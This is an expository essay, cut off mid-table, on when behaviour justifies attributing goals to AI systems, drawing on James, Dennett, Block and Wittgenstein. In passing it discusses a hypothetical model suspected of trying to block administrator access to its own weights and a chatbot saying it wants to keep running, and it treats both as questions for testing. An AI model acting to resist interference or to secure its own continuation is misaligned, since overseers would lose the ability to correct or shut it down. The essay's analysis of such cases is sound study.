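# When behaviour justifies attributing a goal to an AI system

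## What it means to say that a machine has a goal

People often explain what a machine does by naming something it is trying to bring about. They say that a thermostat is trying to keep the room at twenty degrees, that a chess program wants to trade queens, or that a chatbot would rather change the subject. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, calls such a statement a goal attribution and gives its form as "the goal of x is y", where x is a behaviour, a process or sometimes a whole organism, and y is an endpoint. Biologists and philosophers argued for much of the twentieth century about when such statements are true of animals, embryos, torpedoes and steam engines. AI systems have revived the argument, especially language models, because these produce fluent sentences about what they want.

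Whether an AI system has a goal matters for prediction, because an observer who knows the goal can anticipate what the system will do in untested situations. It also matters for safety. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, count the pursuit of goals as a critical element in many worries about harm from AI. Finally, it bears on whether the system has interests. On many accounts, a thing can fare well or badly only if something matters to it, and a goal that events can frustrate is one candidate for what matters to an AI system.

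### The basic terms

MacDermott and colleagues use the example of a mouse in the middle of a very small maze. A piece of cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse can see which. The mouse then moves left or right, and gets the cheese if it chooses the correct side. Suppose it always moves towards the cheese. Most people would say that it wants the cheese, and asking what they mean by this is the easiest way to learn the vocabulary of the subject.

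In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) proposed studying any object by examining its output and how that output relates to its input. Output is any change the object produces in its surroundings, and input is any outside event that affects the object. The mouse's behaviour, in this sense, is its moves considered together with where the cheese was. A *behavioural regularity* is a pattern in what a system does across situations that lets an observer predict further cases. A *disposition* is what a system would do in a given situation, whether or not that situation ever arises. A wine glass is fragile even if nobody drops it, for example, and the mouse may be disposed to climb a barrier that nobody has built. Much of the difficulty in attributing goals arises because observers see only behaviour, while most of what a goal attribution asserts concerns dispositions.

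In decision theory and machine learning, a *policy* is a function that gives the probability of each action in each situation, usually written π(a | s) for action a and situation s. A *utility function* assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes, so getting the cheese might have a higher number than missing it. A policy describes only how the system acts and a utility function only what it prefers, so inferring either from the other requires a further assumption about how competently the system pursues the outcomes it prefers.

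A *goal* is an outcome that a system adjusts its behaviour to bring about. *Goal-directedness* is the extent to which a system behaves as it does because that behaviour tends to bring about some outcome. A *rule* is a standard that sorts acts into correct and mistaken ones, such as "at a fork, turn towards the cheese". If a mouse that usually turns towards the cheese turns away from it, the mouse has broken a pattern, but that alone does not show that it has made a mistake, which is harder to establish.

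Language models fit these definitions less comfortably than mice do. In the strict sense, as Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, explains, such a model is a function that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for each token that might come next. Developers train it on enormous quantities of text, adjusting billions of internal numbers, the weights, so that it gives more probability to the token that actually followed. Further training then rewards replies that human raters or automated graders score highly. To use the model, someone supplies a prompt, which in a chat product usually includes the developer's own instructions and the conversation so far. A program draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, runs the model again, and repeats this until the reply is complete. Because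 each token is a draw, the same prompt can give different replies, and a small difference early on can send the rest of the reply somewhere else entirely. (Developers can turn the randomness down, so that the program nearly always takes the most probable token.)

Shanahan points out that the bare function does nothing until someone embeds it in a larger system of this sort. The behaviour and the policy, in the sense above, therefore belong to the running system. A single reply is one sample from that policy, much as a single run is one trial of the mouse. If a chatbot says in one answer that it wants to keep running, the reader learns only that the policy gives such answers some probability, which is weak evidence that the system has that goal.

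### Romeo and the iron filings

More samples would reveal a regularity, if there is one, but plenty of things behave regularly without having goals. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), the American psychologist William James explained that they lack the ability to reach the same end by different means, which he described as "the fixed end, the varying means". Iron filings fly to a nearby magnet, and Romeo goes to Juliet just as directly if nothing is in the way. But if a card covers the magnet's poles, the filings press against it forever and never travel round its edge, whereas Romeo soon climbs a wall built between him and Juliet or finds another way round. James made the same comparison between air bubbles and a frog under water. When a jar is inverted over each of them, the bubbles lodge beneath the glass, while the frog searches about, swims down and escapes under the rim.

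The filings move, if anything, more regularly than Romeo does. Anyone who knows the positions of the magnet and the filings can predict which way the filings will go. Romeo's routes vary, but they regularly lead to the same outcome. An observer who had only a record of his past routes would never predict that he would climb the wall, but one who knew where he was trying to get to might. Until a card blocks the filings and a wall blocks Romeo, the two cases look the same, so no number of observations made without obstacles would distinguish them.

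In *Cognitive ethology*, Bennett states this idea more exactly, in a form he traces to the philosopher Charles Taylor. A goal G can explain an animal's behaviour only if the animal reliably performs *any* action that would soon bring it to G, given its build and situation, provided it is physically able to. An animal whose goal is eating kills when killing would get it food and climbs when climbing would. Killing and climbing have nothing in common as movements, but they form one pattern because each leads to eating in its circumstances. The same goes for the mouse's left and right turns.

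James went further and took the pursuit of ends by a choice of means as the criterion of mind. His own examples show how large a step that is. If an experimenter puts acid on the right knee of a headless frog, the frog wipes it off with its right foot. If that foot is amputated, the frog will often use its left foot instead. The physiologist Eduard Pflüger and the writer George Henry Lewes reasoned that a mere trigger mechanism would have set the stump waving uselessly, so the frog's spinal cord must act for a purpose. James reported their argument without endorsing it. A reader today can accept that the wiping has varied means and a constant end while doubting that a headless frog has a mind, and most later writers on goals have kept those two claims separate.

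### Persistence and plasticity

In the middle of the twentieth century, philosophers tried to build definitions out of contrasts like James's. Richard Braithwaite proposed *plasticity* as a mark of having a goal, and Ernest Nagel added *persistence*. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, illustrate both with a homing torpedo. The torpedo is plastic because it reaches the target ship whether the crew launches it from the south or the west. It is persistent because, if the noise of passing whales draws it off course, it turns back towards the ship once the noise fades. Kodaj (2023), in *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology*, applies the two marks to a rat in a maze with food at the centre. The rat reaches the food from any entrance, and if someone blocks a passage, it takes another. Kodaj then defines having a goal in terms of the two marks: x has the goal of reaching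 state G if x has a plastic and persistent disposition to reach G.

Goals are defined here by dispositions rather than by outcomes actually reached, because goal-seekers often fail. A mouse behind a pane of glass may want the cheese as much as a mouse that is eating it, and it counts as having that goal because it would reach the cheese if someone lifted the glass. Goals that do not exist are a harder case. Lee and McShea recall Israel Scheffler's objection that people have searched for the philosopher's stone and the Holy Grail, which cannot steer anyone towards them because they do not exist. It is not obvious what such a searcher is disposed to *reach*, so a good behavioural account has to find the pattern in the searching itself.

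Persistence and plasticity both come in degrees, and Lee and McShea measured them in bacteria swimming up a chemical gradient and in a person following a gradient of heat. They score persistence by how much more likely than chance a system is to move towards the goal after a disturbance. They score plasticity by how much the path lengthens as the starting point gets further away, compared with the path of a system that heads straight for the goal. The two scores seem to be partly independent, which suggests that there may be no single measure of how goal-directed a system is. The same system can also score differently in different surroundings. Lee and McShea say that no score marks a threshold for being goal-directed. Their measures apply to systems that people already agree have goals.

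A marble in a bowl makes it hard to say which systems have goals. Release the marble anywhere on the side of the bowl and it rolls to the bottom; nudge it and it rolls back. It seems to be plastic and persistent, yet nobody thinks it has a goal. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, observes that a pendulum in a gust of wind behaves the same way, as do a vast number of other systems that settle into equilibrium. One could accept that all of these systems are goal-directed, and someone who thinks of goal-directedness as a matter of degree can put the marble near the bottom of the scale. Nagel objected that a term that applies to nearly every process no longer distinguishes anything.

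Nagel required that the variables governing the system be independent of one another, apart from any connection the system itself sets up between them. His example was the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that regulates the speed of a steam engine. When the governor is disconnected, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms. The marble fails this requirement because the laws of motion already tie the force that pulls it back to its distance from the bottom of the bowl. Bedau found counterexamples to several versions of the requirement. A magnet placed under a steel pendulum bob adds a second, independent restoring force, but surely doesn't give the pendulum a goal. And if the test is whether the connection can be broken, the marble passes too, since shattering the bowl breaks its connection just as disconnecting the governor breaks the engine's.

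Bedau thinks the approach fails because it leaves out value, and goals have something to do with what is good. Kodaj replies that a man who counts the blades of grass in his garden for no reason plainly has a goal, even though nothing good or bad depends on it. This reply is stronger in the case of machines, because it is far from clear that anything is good *for* them.

Kodaj also has a much simpler answer to the marble example, which is that the marble is not persistent. With maze-like barriers fixed to the inside of the bowl, it gets stuck on its way down. The barriers serve the same purpose as James's card. This is probably the most useful of the replies for judging AI systems, since it requires one more trial and no theory of value or mechanism. It does not settle every case, because a marble will roll round a small peg and a mouse will give up at a high enough wall. They differ in the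 range of obstacles they can get past, so a verdict about either one has to mention that range.

### What a testable attribution has to specify

Before anyone can check an attribution, it must state the system that has the goal, the goal, the range, and the rival explanation it is supposed to improve on.

When we attribute a goal to a chatbot, we need to specify which system we mean, which is already clear in the case of a mouse. We could mean the bare model, the application around it, the persona it presents, or a single conversation, and evidence about one of these may not apply to another.

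It is hard to say exactly which goal a system has, even when the system is a mouse seeking cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask whether the mouse is after this piece of cheese, any piece of cheese, or an end to its hunger, and whether it would still go for cheese that it could only eat later. They also discuss a language model whose suspected goal is to block "sudo" access to its weights (sudo is the command that gives a user administrator powers on a server). The model's goal might instead be to stop all outside interference, or to finish a task that the interference would interrupt. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that no measure of goal-directedness can claim to be objective. That may go too far, because experiments can answer some of their questions, for example by swapping the cheese and watching what the mouse does. But it is always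 possible to think of a finer distinction than anyone has tested.

Freshwater plankton change their depth over the course of the day. The philosopher Larry Wright, whose example Okasha discusses, held that the goal of this behaviour is to keep the light around them roughly constant, which an experimenter can establish with artificial lamps, while its function, the benefit it serves, is to keep their oxygen supply steady. Okasha thinks the benefit is more likely to be something else that goes along with light, such as avoiding predators, but he accepts that goal and function can differ in this way. It is similarly easy to confuse the outcome that a trained system pursues with the outcome that training rewarded, because the two may be different things that happened to go together during training.

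Some situations provide no evidence about whether a system has a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a maze with no cheese in it, where a mouse searching for cheese and a mouse wandering at random look alike. They also imagine replacing the cheese with a black hole, which the mouse ends up in whichever way it moves. A trial can support attributing a goal only if the system's behaviour affects whether the outcome occurs. Even in trials that meet this condition, a narrow claim such as "this mouse, when hungry, goes to cheese it can smell in mazes of this size" is less interesting than "mice want cheese" but much easier to defend.

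The trials worth running are those in which a goal and a rival explanation predict different behaviour. If the cheese is always on the left, a mouse that wants cheese and a mouse with a habit of turning left will do the same thing, however many times the trial is repeated. One run with the cheese on the right might distinguish them. For a chatbot that says it wants to keep running, an obvious rival explanation is that its training text contains many stories in which machines plead for their lives, and that the prompt resembled the opening of one. An experimenter could keep the stakes the same and remove everything that sounds like such a story. It may also help to look inside the system. A forum post, *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, defends judging goals by behaviour but adds that this is no reason to ignore internal structure, which may offer the only practical way to find out what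 the system would do in situations that nobody can stage.

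## Dennett's test: does treating the system as an agent predict what it does?

Someone who knows that Romeo wants to reach Juliet can predict that he will climb the wall between them, even if they know nothing about his muscles or nerves. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) made this everyday kind of prediction a test of whether a system has beliefs and desires. It has them, he held, if treating it as a rational agent reliably predicts much of its behaviour. He had introduced the idea in *Intentional Systems* (1971), which discusses systems whose behaviour people can at least sometimes explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to them. Philosophers call the view that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if attributing them explains its behaviour well *interpretationism*. For an interpretationist, a system's goal is whatever it desires on the best interpretation of its behaviour.

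### The three stances

Dennett describes three strategies, which he calls stances, for predicting what a thing will do. From the *physical stance*, an observer finds out what the thing is made of and what is acting on it, then applies the laws of physics. A cook does this roughly when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. The strategy should work for everything in principle, but it is too laborious to use on most complicated things.

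An observer taking the *design stance* ignores what a thing is made of and assumes it will do what it was designed to do. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at how it is set, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. Such predictions fail when the clock breaks or somebody fills it with liquid helium, and the observer then has to use physics instead. The strategy also works for hearts and stamens, with evolution in place of a designer.

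From the *intentional stance*, the observer predicts the thing by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The procedure has four steps:

1. Decide to treat the system as a rational agent.
2. Work out which beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out which desires it ought to have, on the same grounds.
4. Predict that it will act to further those desires in the light of those beliefs.

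Dennett limits the observer to beliefs the system "ought" to have because, if the observer could attribute any beliefs at all, any behaviour would fit any goal. A mouse that runs away from cheese might want the cheese badly and believe that it lies in the opposite direction. Dennett's rule is to attribute all the truths that are relevant to the system's interests and that its experience has made available. A mouse that has looked at the cheese therefore believes the cheese is where the mouse saw it. Attributing a false belief requires a special explanation, such as a lie from a trusted friend. For people, the basic desires are the familiar ones (survival, food, comfort, the absence of pain), along with desires for whatever they think will secure these. A bizarre or self-destructive desire also requires a special explanation. The observer starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises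 downward as circumstances require.

### A chess program and a thermostat

Suppose a chess program can take its opponent's knight, but would lose a rook a few moves later if it did. An observer who treats the program as rational assumes that it will choose the best move it can find. The program ought to believe the truth about where every piece stands and about the results of any line of play short enough for it to search. It ought to desire checkmate and, as a means to that, to keep its stronger pieces. A rook is worth more than a knight, so the observer predicts that the program will leave the knight alone.

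Someone could reach the same prediction from the design stance by reading the program's code and doing its calculations by hand, but for a strong program this would take many lifetimes. The intentional stance takes a few seconds but is less exact. Dennett estimates that in a typical position perhaps half a dozen legal moves have anything in their favour. Someone using the intentional stance often cannot tell which of these the program will choose, but can still rule out most legal moves.

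The procedure works on a thermostat too. The thermostat ought to believe that the room is too cold or warm enough and that the boiler is on or off, and it ought to desire a room at twenty degrees. The observer predicts that it will turn the boiler off once it believes the room has reached twenty degrees, and it does. Unlike with the chess program, an engineer can get the same prediction from the wiring with no more effort.

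We also have very little basis for saying what the thermostat's beliefs and desires are about. Dennett points out that the same mechanism, attached to other devices, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. It has a goal concerning temperature only because someone has connected it to a heat sensor and a boiler. He then imagines giving it an eye that can recognise shivering people, an ear so that someone can tell it how cold it is, and enough geography to conclude that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. It also chooses its own fuel, buys from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. Each addition leaves fewer other jobs that the device could do without internal reorganisation, and so fewer ways to interpret it. Eventually only one interpretation is left in practice, although others always remain possible in principle.

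Dennett holds that there is no single point at which a thermostat of this sort starts to have real beliefs. The richer a system's connections to the world, the more specific the goals an observer can justifiably attribute to it. This partly answers the question of whether a mouse wants this cheese, any cheese or an end to its hunger. An observer can justifiably choose between these goals only if the mouse's behaviour responds to the differences between them.

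### Why an attribution can be true and not merely handy

So far, the intentional stance might be just a convenience for observers who cannot do the physics. The philosopher Robert Nozick raised this objection to Dennett by imagining Martians so intelligent that they can predict everything people do by tracking subatomic particles. They would not need to attribute beliefs or desires to us. If having beliefs just means that attributing them helps predict behaviour, then we would have beliefs from our own point of view but not from the Martians'.

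Dennett replied that the Martians would be missing something that is really there. When a stockbroker decides to order 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians predict the exact movements of his fingers as he dials and the exact vibrations of his vocal cords. But he could have dialled with the other hand or used different words, or another broker could have placed the order, and the market would have responded the same way. In each case somebody ordered 500 shares, which a description in terms of particles does not reveal. Bennett similarly said that an animal's killing and climbing form one pattern because both lead to eating.

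In a second version of the story, a Martian competes with a human at prediction. Both watch Mrs Gardner answer the phone. She asks whether her husband is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and tells him to pick up a bottle of wine. The human predicts that within an hour a car will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after an immense calculation that includes the car slowing at an intersection five miles away to avoid a collision. The human's success would look like magic to a Martian who knew nothing of beliefs and desires.

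Dennett holds that observers choose whether to adopt the intentional stance towards a system, but how well the stance would work is an objective fact. He can therefore say that an attribution is true when it belongs to the interpretation that best predicts the system, even if nobody ever makes the predictions.

### How much noise a pattern survives

The reply to Nozick depends on the idea of a pattern that is really there, which Dennett (1991) explained in *Real Patterns*. His example is six pictures, each made of 900 black or white dots. A program printed each picture as ten rows of ninety dots, alternating ten black dots with ten white ones in every row. This makes five black bars, a pattern he calls *bar code*. The program also reversed some of the dots at random, and the number reversed varied from picture to picture.

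Sending one of these pictures dot by dot takes 900 bits, one for each dot. Dennett calls this complete listing the bit map. Mathematicians count a series as random if no description of it is shorter than its bit map. Dennett applies the same idea to patterns, and says that data contain a real pattern if some description of them takes fewer bits than the bit map, even if nobody ever finds that description. For these pictures, the shorter description would be "bar code, with the following exceptions", followed by a list of the wrong dots.

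The table gives the noise levels, which Bedau and Humphreys (2008) reprint with the paper in *Emergence*. The last column shows roughly the fewest bits needed to encode the list of exceptions. Information theory gives this minimum as 900 × H(n), where n is the share of reversed dots and H(n) = −n log₂ n − (1 − n) log₂(1 − n).

| Picture | Dots reversed | Expected exceptions | Bits needed to list them |
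|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1% | 9 | 73 |
| B | 10% | 90 | 422 |
| A and C | 25% | 225 | 730 |
| E | 33% | 297 | 823 |
| F | 50% | 450 | 900 |

At 1 per cent noise the saving is very large. At 33 per cent it is only about 77 bits, and describing the bars uses up some of that. At 50 per cent there is no saving. The same program produced picture F and the others, but nobody can see bars in F, and Dennett declines to say that it contains an undetectable pattern. Compression software gives similar results. The website Geometry Matters reproduces six images by Tyler Millhouse with increasing amounts of noise. Each is 65 kilobytes uncompressed, and they compress to 1, 19, 30, 46, 58 and 65 kilobytes.

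A pattern like bar code can therefore survive any level of noise below 50 per cent, as long as there is enough data. Describing the bars takes a fixed number of bits, while the number of bits saved grows with every dot. At 45 per cent noise each dot saves less than a hundredth of a bit, so it would take thousands of dots to offset the bits used by even a short description. Similarly, a system's slight tendency towards some outcome may be real, but an observer needs many more trials to establish it than to establish a strong one.

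This definition also explains why some attributions are empty. The letter "F" doesn't count as a short description of picture F, because a code that gave every possible 900-dot picture its own name would need names 900 bits long, which would save nothing. Attributing a new goal to a system after each thing it does always fits the behaviour, but like naming the pictures one by one, it compresses nothing.

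Dennett moves from dots to agents using John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every tick, a cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on next, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and every other cell goes off. In principle, someone could build a working computer out of these cells and program it to play chess. One design for a machine that includes such a computer needs about ten trillion cells. An observer who applies the rule can predict every cell perfectly, but only by calculating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks. An observer who realises that the computer is playing chess can work out its likely next move in their head, though the prediction may be wrong because the program may play badly. Nothing in the grid is hidden, so the chess player's goal is not just a stand-in for facts that the observer lacks. The same reasoning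 would apply to a neural network even if a researcher could read every number in it.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that something inside the system must also correspond to the pattern. He held that beliefs are real only if they exist as structures in the brain, rather like written sentences. Dennett answered with another set of pictures, which he made by repeatedly applying a simple process that sharpened contrasts to smooth clusters of dots. The result looked very like a bar code, although no part of the process specified bars with hard edges. Similarly, a system could reliably steer towards an outcome without any single component that represents it.

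Other philosophers have questioned whether compression is the right test. *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) accepts that data are compressible if and only if they contain a pattern, but argues that the practice of data scientists undermines the inference from this to the reality of high-level descriptions such as Dennett's. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) proposes a stricter criterion, under which a pattern is genuine only if a short program is enough to interpret the physical system as having it. This seems useful when attributing goals, since a sufficiently contorted interpretation could find almost any goal in almost anything.

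### When two patterns fit equally well

Data can contain more than one real pattern. Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot in a series. Jones bets on a simple bar-code pattern and accepts that he will be wrong about a third of the time. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he bets on a much more complicated pattern and is wrong only 5 per cent of the time. Brown thinks his pattern is more real. Jones replies that his own takes far less work, so he can place more bets and is getting at least as rich. Dennett counts both patterns as real, since neither man would make money by betting on an illusion.

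Dennett then applies this to people. Jones and Brown interpret a woman called Ella, and they agree about most of what she believes and wants. They sometimes disagree about what she will do, even about whether she will take her own life. Over the years each is right in some of these disagreements, with no pattern that would help either one improve. Dennett says there may be no deeper fact about which interpretation gives Ella's real beliefs and desires, and the choice between them is a practical one. Some interpretations are still worse than others, and Jones's fails if he can save it only by supposing that Ella mistook bullets for foil-wrapped chocolates.

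Ties of this sort should be harder to sustain for an AI system than for Ella, because an experimenter can put a language model back into the same situation a thousand times and can invent situations in which the two interpretations predict different things. If the interpretations still predict equally well after these tests, then on Dennett's view the system's behaviour supports both goals.

Other interpretationists draw less alarming conclusions about ties between rival interpretations. Donald Davidson, who also held that interpreting behaviour reveals beliefs and desires, compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature. Dennett objects that the analogy fails because switching temperature scales never changes what we predict, while Jones's and Brown's interpretations lead to different predictions. David Lewis, in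 *Radical Interpretation* (1974), started from all the physical facts about a man called Karl and looked for the assignment of beliefs, desires and meanings that best satisfies a set of principles, including one that requires Karl to be roughly rational. Lewis also took beliefs and desires to be inner states with characteristic causes and effects, so he gave more weight than Dennett did to what happens inside Karl.

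### What interpretationists conclude about language models

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, defend the idea that a language model is a cultural technology like a photocopier, which passes on meanings that human authors put into the original text. But models sometimes seem to coin a new name for a new thing, and no human author can have given that name its meaning. This problem led them to interpretationism. The problem would disappear if the model itself had beliefs, desires and intentions, and an interpretationist can say that it does, provided that attributing them explains its behaviour well. Their conclusion about goals is therefore conditional, and they do not identify any particular thing that a model wants. They add that on this view very simple creatures can have desires, and that attributing desires implies nothing about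 consciousness, sentience or intelligence.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) describe interpretationism as the view that a system's desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are the views that would have to be true for those actions to promote them. One objection is that a chatbot can only produce text, which may not count as acting. They reply that some models control robot arms, and that a person whose whole life took place in text could still want things.

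Their main evidence comes from games and programming. In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money with a responder, and neither gets anything if the responder refuses. An early version of ChatGPT that had already played the responder tended to make more generous offers when it became the proposer. This is suggestive but fairly weak evidence, because the prompt presumably included the record of the earlier round, which could have changed the offer in many ways. Coding agents, which are language models with access to files and tools, provide stronger evidence. They break a large task into smaller ones, write and test code, and try something else when a plan fails. This behaviour fits James's description of a fixed end with varying means, and it is hard to predict at all without mentioning the task.

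Goldstein and Levinstein still hesitate to attribute goals to language models because the goal comes from the user's instructions, each session starts without memories of earlier ones, and training seems to produce a mix of tendencies with no clear order of priority. They think the most serious problem may be that models' answers change with small changes of wording, and they conclude that the data do not settle whether language models have goals. The point about instructions looks like the weakest objection, since an employee who adopts a goal because the boss asked for it still has the goal. But the instructions do matter for which goal to attribute, because "wants the tests to pass" and "wants to do whatever the prompt requests" lead to different predictions once the prompt changes.

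The philosopher List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, is more positive. He says free will requires goal-directed action based on states such as beliefs and desires, alternatives to choose from, and control over the action. He defines a desire as a representation of a state to be achieved, or a ranking of such states. List thinks there are good reasons to view many AI systems as having beliefs and desires in this sense, though he does not try to settle whether any current system has free will.

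List also revises Dennett's test. He treats predictability from the intentional stance as *evidence* that a system is an agent, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive, and not as what makes it an agent. He adds a testable requirement. A goal counts as a cause of an action only if the system would not have acted that way without the goal, and would still have acted that way with the goal in other similar circumstances.

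In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers says that a system has a *quasi-belief* that p if its behaviour can be interpreted, under an appropriate scheme, as that of something that believes p. He defines a *quasi-desire* in the same way. Interpretationists would call these beliefs and desires. People who reject interpretationism can also use the definitions, because Chalmers's view, *quasi-interpretivism*, leaves open whether language models have beliefs or desires in any further sense. Chalmers concludes that the language models we talk to have quasi-desires.

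Chalmers attributes the quasi-desires to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation, not to the abstract model or a piece of hardware. Dung and Thormann (2026) leave open whether mental states belong to model instances, conversation threads or something similar, and refer readers to Goldstein and Lederman as well as Chalmers. The answer matters for prediction because a goal that belongs to one conversation supports predictions about the rest of that conversation but not about the next.

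All of these writers have to decide how much weight to give to what a model says about itself. Dennett noticed that language makes desires look more precise than they are. A customer who orders baked beans has no answer ready if the waiter asks how many. Once people have declared a precise desire, though, they usually come to want exactly that. A chatbot asked what it wants will also state a precise desire, because it has to answer in words. An interpretationist treats that answer as one more piece of behaviour, which is good evidence of a goal only to the extent that it helps to predict the model's other behaviour.

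### The objection that goals come too cheaply

Dennett applied the intentional stance to clams, apple trees and even lightning, which an electrician once told him "always wants to find the best way to ground". Critics take such examples as a reason to reject the view. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, argues that interpretationism attributes mental states to artificial systems that lack them. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, makes a similar complaint about quasi-desires. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, used a short list of rules to turn its users' remarks back into questions. One could say that it had a quasi-desire to know more about the person it was talking to. But Congdon thinks ELIZA differs in kind from a modern language model, and that a definition covering both leaves out what matters.

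Dennett's test is harder to pass than it looks, because the attributed beliefs and desires must help predict what the system does, not just fit it afterwards. Dennett illustrated this with the lectern in the room where he was speaking. One could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This fits its behaviour but adds no predictive power, because everyone already knew that the lectern would not move, and the beliefs and desires were chosen to match.

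ELIZA fails Dennett's test. If it wanted to know more about a person, it would use the person's answers. It would notice a contradiction, and it would stop asking about a brother after learning that there was no brother. These predictions are mostly wrong. Attributing the goal to ELIZA works only for the few exchanges that suggested it, while its short list of rules predicts everything it does.

The thermostat is a harder case than the lightning, because the intentional stance predicts its behaviour without error. One can follow Dennett and accept that it has a minimal goal. Lederman and Mahowald make this easier to accept by separating desires from consciousness and intelligence, so saying that a simple thing has desires implies little else about it. Alternatively, one can require the intentional stance to do better than any equally simple explanation from the design stance. This rules out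 the thermostat as well as the lightning, but not a chess program. List leans towards this requirement when he says that the case for agency is especially strong where the intentional stance is explanatorily necessary. The stricter test is more informative for AI systems, because few people who ask whether a chatbot has goals want to know only whether it meets a standard that a thermostat also meets. MacDermott and colleagues have since turned the general idea behind Dennett's test into a formal measure.

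None of this will satisfy someone who shares Congdon's sense that real desire is a different kind of thing from a predictable pattern. But they need to say what else desire requires and how anyone could tell whether a machine has it.

### Block's lookup table

The philosopher Ned Block tried to show that intelligence requires something more than sensible behaviour. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), he imagined a machine that can hold an hour-long typed conversation with a human judge. Its programmers have stored every possible conversation of that length in which the machine's side makes sense. Each time the judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. Its replies are as sensible as a person's, whatever the judge types, but Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster because it only looks them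 up.

If the machine presents itself as someone who wants to win an argument, we can predict its replies very well by taking the intentional stance. When the judge blocks one line of argument, the machine will try another, so obstacles will not reveal that it is only playing a part. An interpretationist seems bound to say that it wants to win.

One reply is that no such machine could exist. If the judge chooses from only 1,000 possible remarks at each turn and the conversation lasts thirty turns, the table must cover 1,000³⁰, or 10⁹⁰, different conversations, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Dennett describes this problem of *combinatorial explosion* while discussing how brains work. A slight increase in what a system has to cope with tends to multiply its internal complexity many times over, so any finite system that copes as well as people do must be using some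 compact and general method. Block's table corresponds to the bit map in *Real Patterns*, and it is too large for any real system to store.

Block could answer that this misses the point, because Dennett claims that being predictable in the right way is "all there is" to being a believer, and a claim about what something consists in has to hold for imaginary cases too. This seems right, and it leaves the interpretationist with three options. They could accept that the table-machine would have goals, odd as that sounds. They could say, as Block did, that the intelligence on display is the programmers', since they chose every reply. Or they could adopt List's version, on which good prediction is evidence of agency but can mislead in a sufficiently strange case.

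On that last version, the practical question is how closely an AI system resembles the table. Goldstein and Levinstein cite two experiments against the common sceptical claim that language models merely adapt memorised answers. In one, researchers trained a small network on sequences of moves from the board game Othello. The game has four possible opening moves, and the researchers left out of the training data every game that began with one particular opening move. The network played just as well in those games as in the others.

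In the other experiment, a network learned modular addition, the kind of arithmetic used on a clock face. Early in training it answered every question from its training data correctly but did badly on new ones, as a lookup table would. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it had learned a general method and did well on new questions too. It had also lost the components that stored the memorised answers.

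Neither network was pursuing a goal in any interesting sense, so the experiments show only that training can produce something other than a lookup table. But they suggest how to check a suspected goal. A lookup table can answer only the cases stored in it, so the most informative trials are those in which the system can reach the outcome only by a route absent from its training data.

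## Wittgenstein's question: what makes behaviour the following of a rule?

A system that copes with cases absent from its training has learned something general, but not necessarily what its trainers intended. The best-known example comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), which imagines a teacher who has taught a pupil to write out number series. When she tells him to "add 2", he writes 0, 2, 4, 6, and he passes every test up to 1000. She then asks him to continue, and he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. When she objects, he doesn't understand what is wrong. He thought this was what she wanted, and he insists that he went on in the same way as before.

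Wittgenstein suggests that this pupil may find it natural to understand "add 2" as other people would understand an order to add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, and a larger number after each further thousand. Similarly, someone might find it natural to respond to pointing by looking from the fingertip back towards the wrist. Repeating the old examples doesn't help, because they fit the pupil's way of continuing just as well as the teacher's.

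The pupil still seems to have made a mistake, because the teacher meant him to write 1002 after 1000. But she was not thinking of that step when she gave the order, let alone of the step from 100,034 to 100,036. Writing down a formula would not settle what she meant, because people can apply a formula in more than one way too. In section 201 Wittgenstein turns this into a paradox. If we can interpret a rule so that any action accords with it, then no rule can determine what anyone should do. We can also interpret the rule so that the same action conflicts with it, so the words "accord" and "conflict" stop meaning anything.

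Up to 1000, the pupil's answers *accord with* the rule "add 2", meaning that they are the answers the rule requires, whatever his reason for giving them. To *follow* the rule, he has to act under it, so that it sets the standard for whether his answers are correct. A goal also sets a standard, so a mouse that wants the cheese on its left but turns right has made a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) makes the connection using a person who desires a particular kind of cigar. Smoking that kind accords with the desire, and smoking another kind does not. If no fact settles which answers accord with the pupil's rule, there may also be no fact about which outcomes would satisfy a machine's desire.

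### Plus and quus

The American philosopher Saul Kripke sharpened the problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He presented it as Wittgenstein's argument as it had struck him, and he doubted whether Wittgenstein would have accepted his version. Kripke invents a function called *quus*:

- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
- x quus y = 5, otherwise

| Numbers | Plus | Quus |
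|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 20 and 30 | 50 | 50 |
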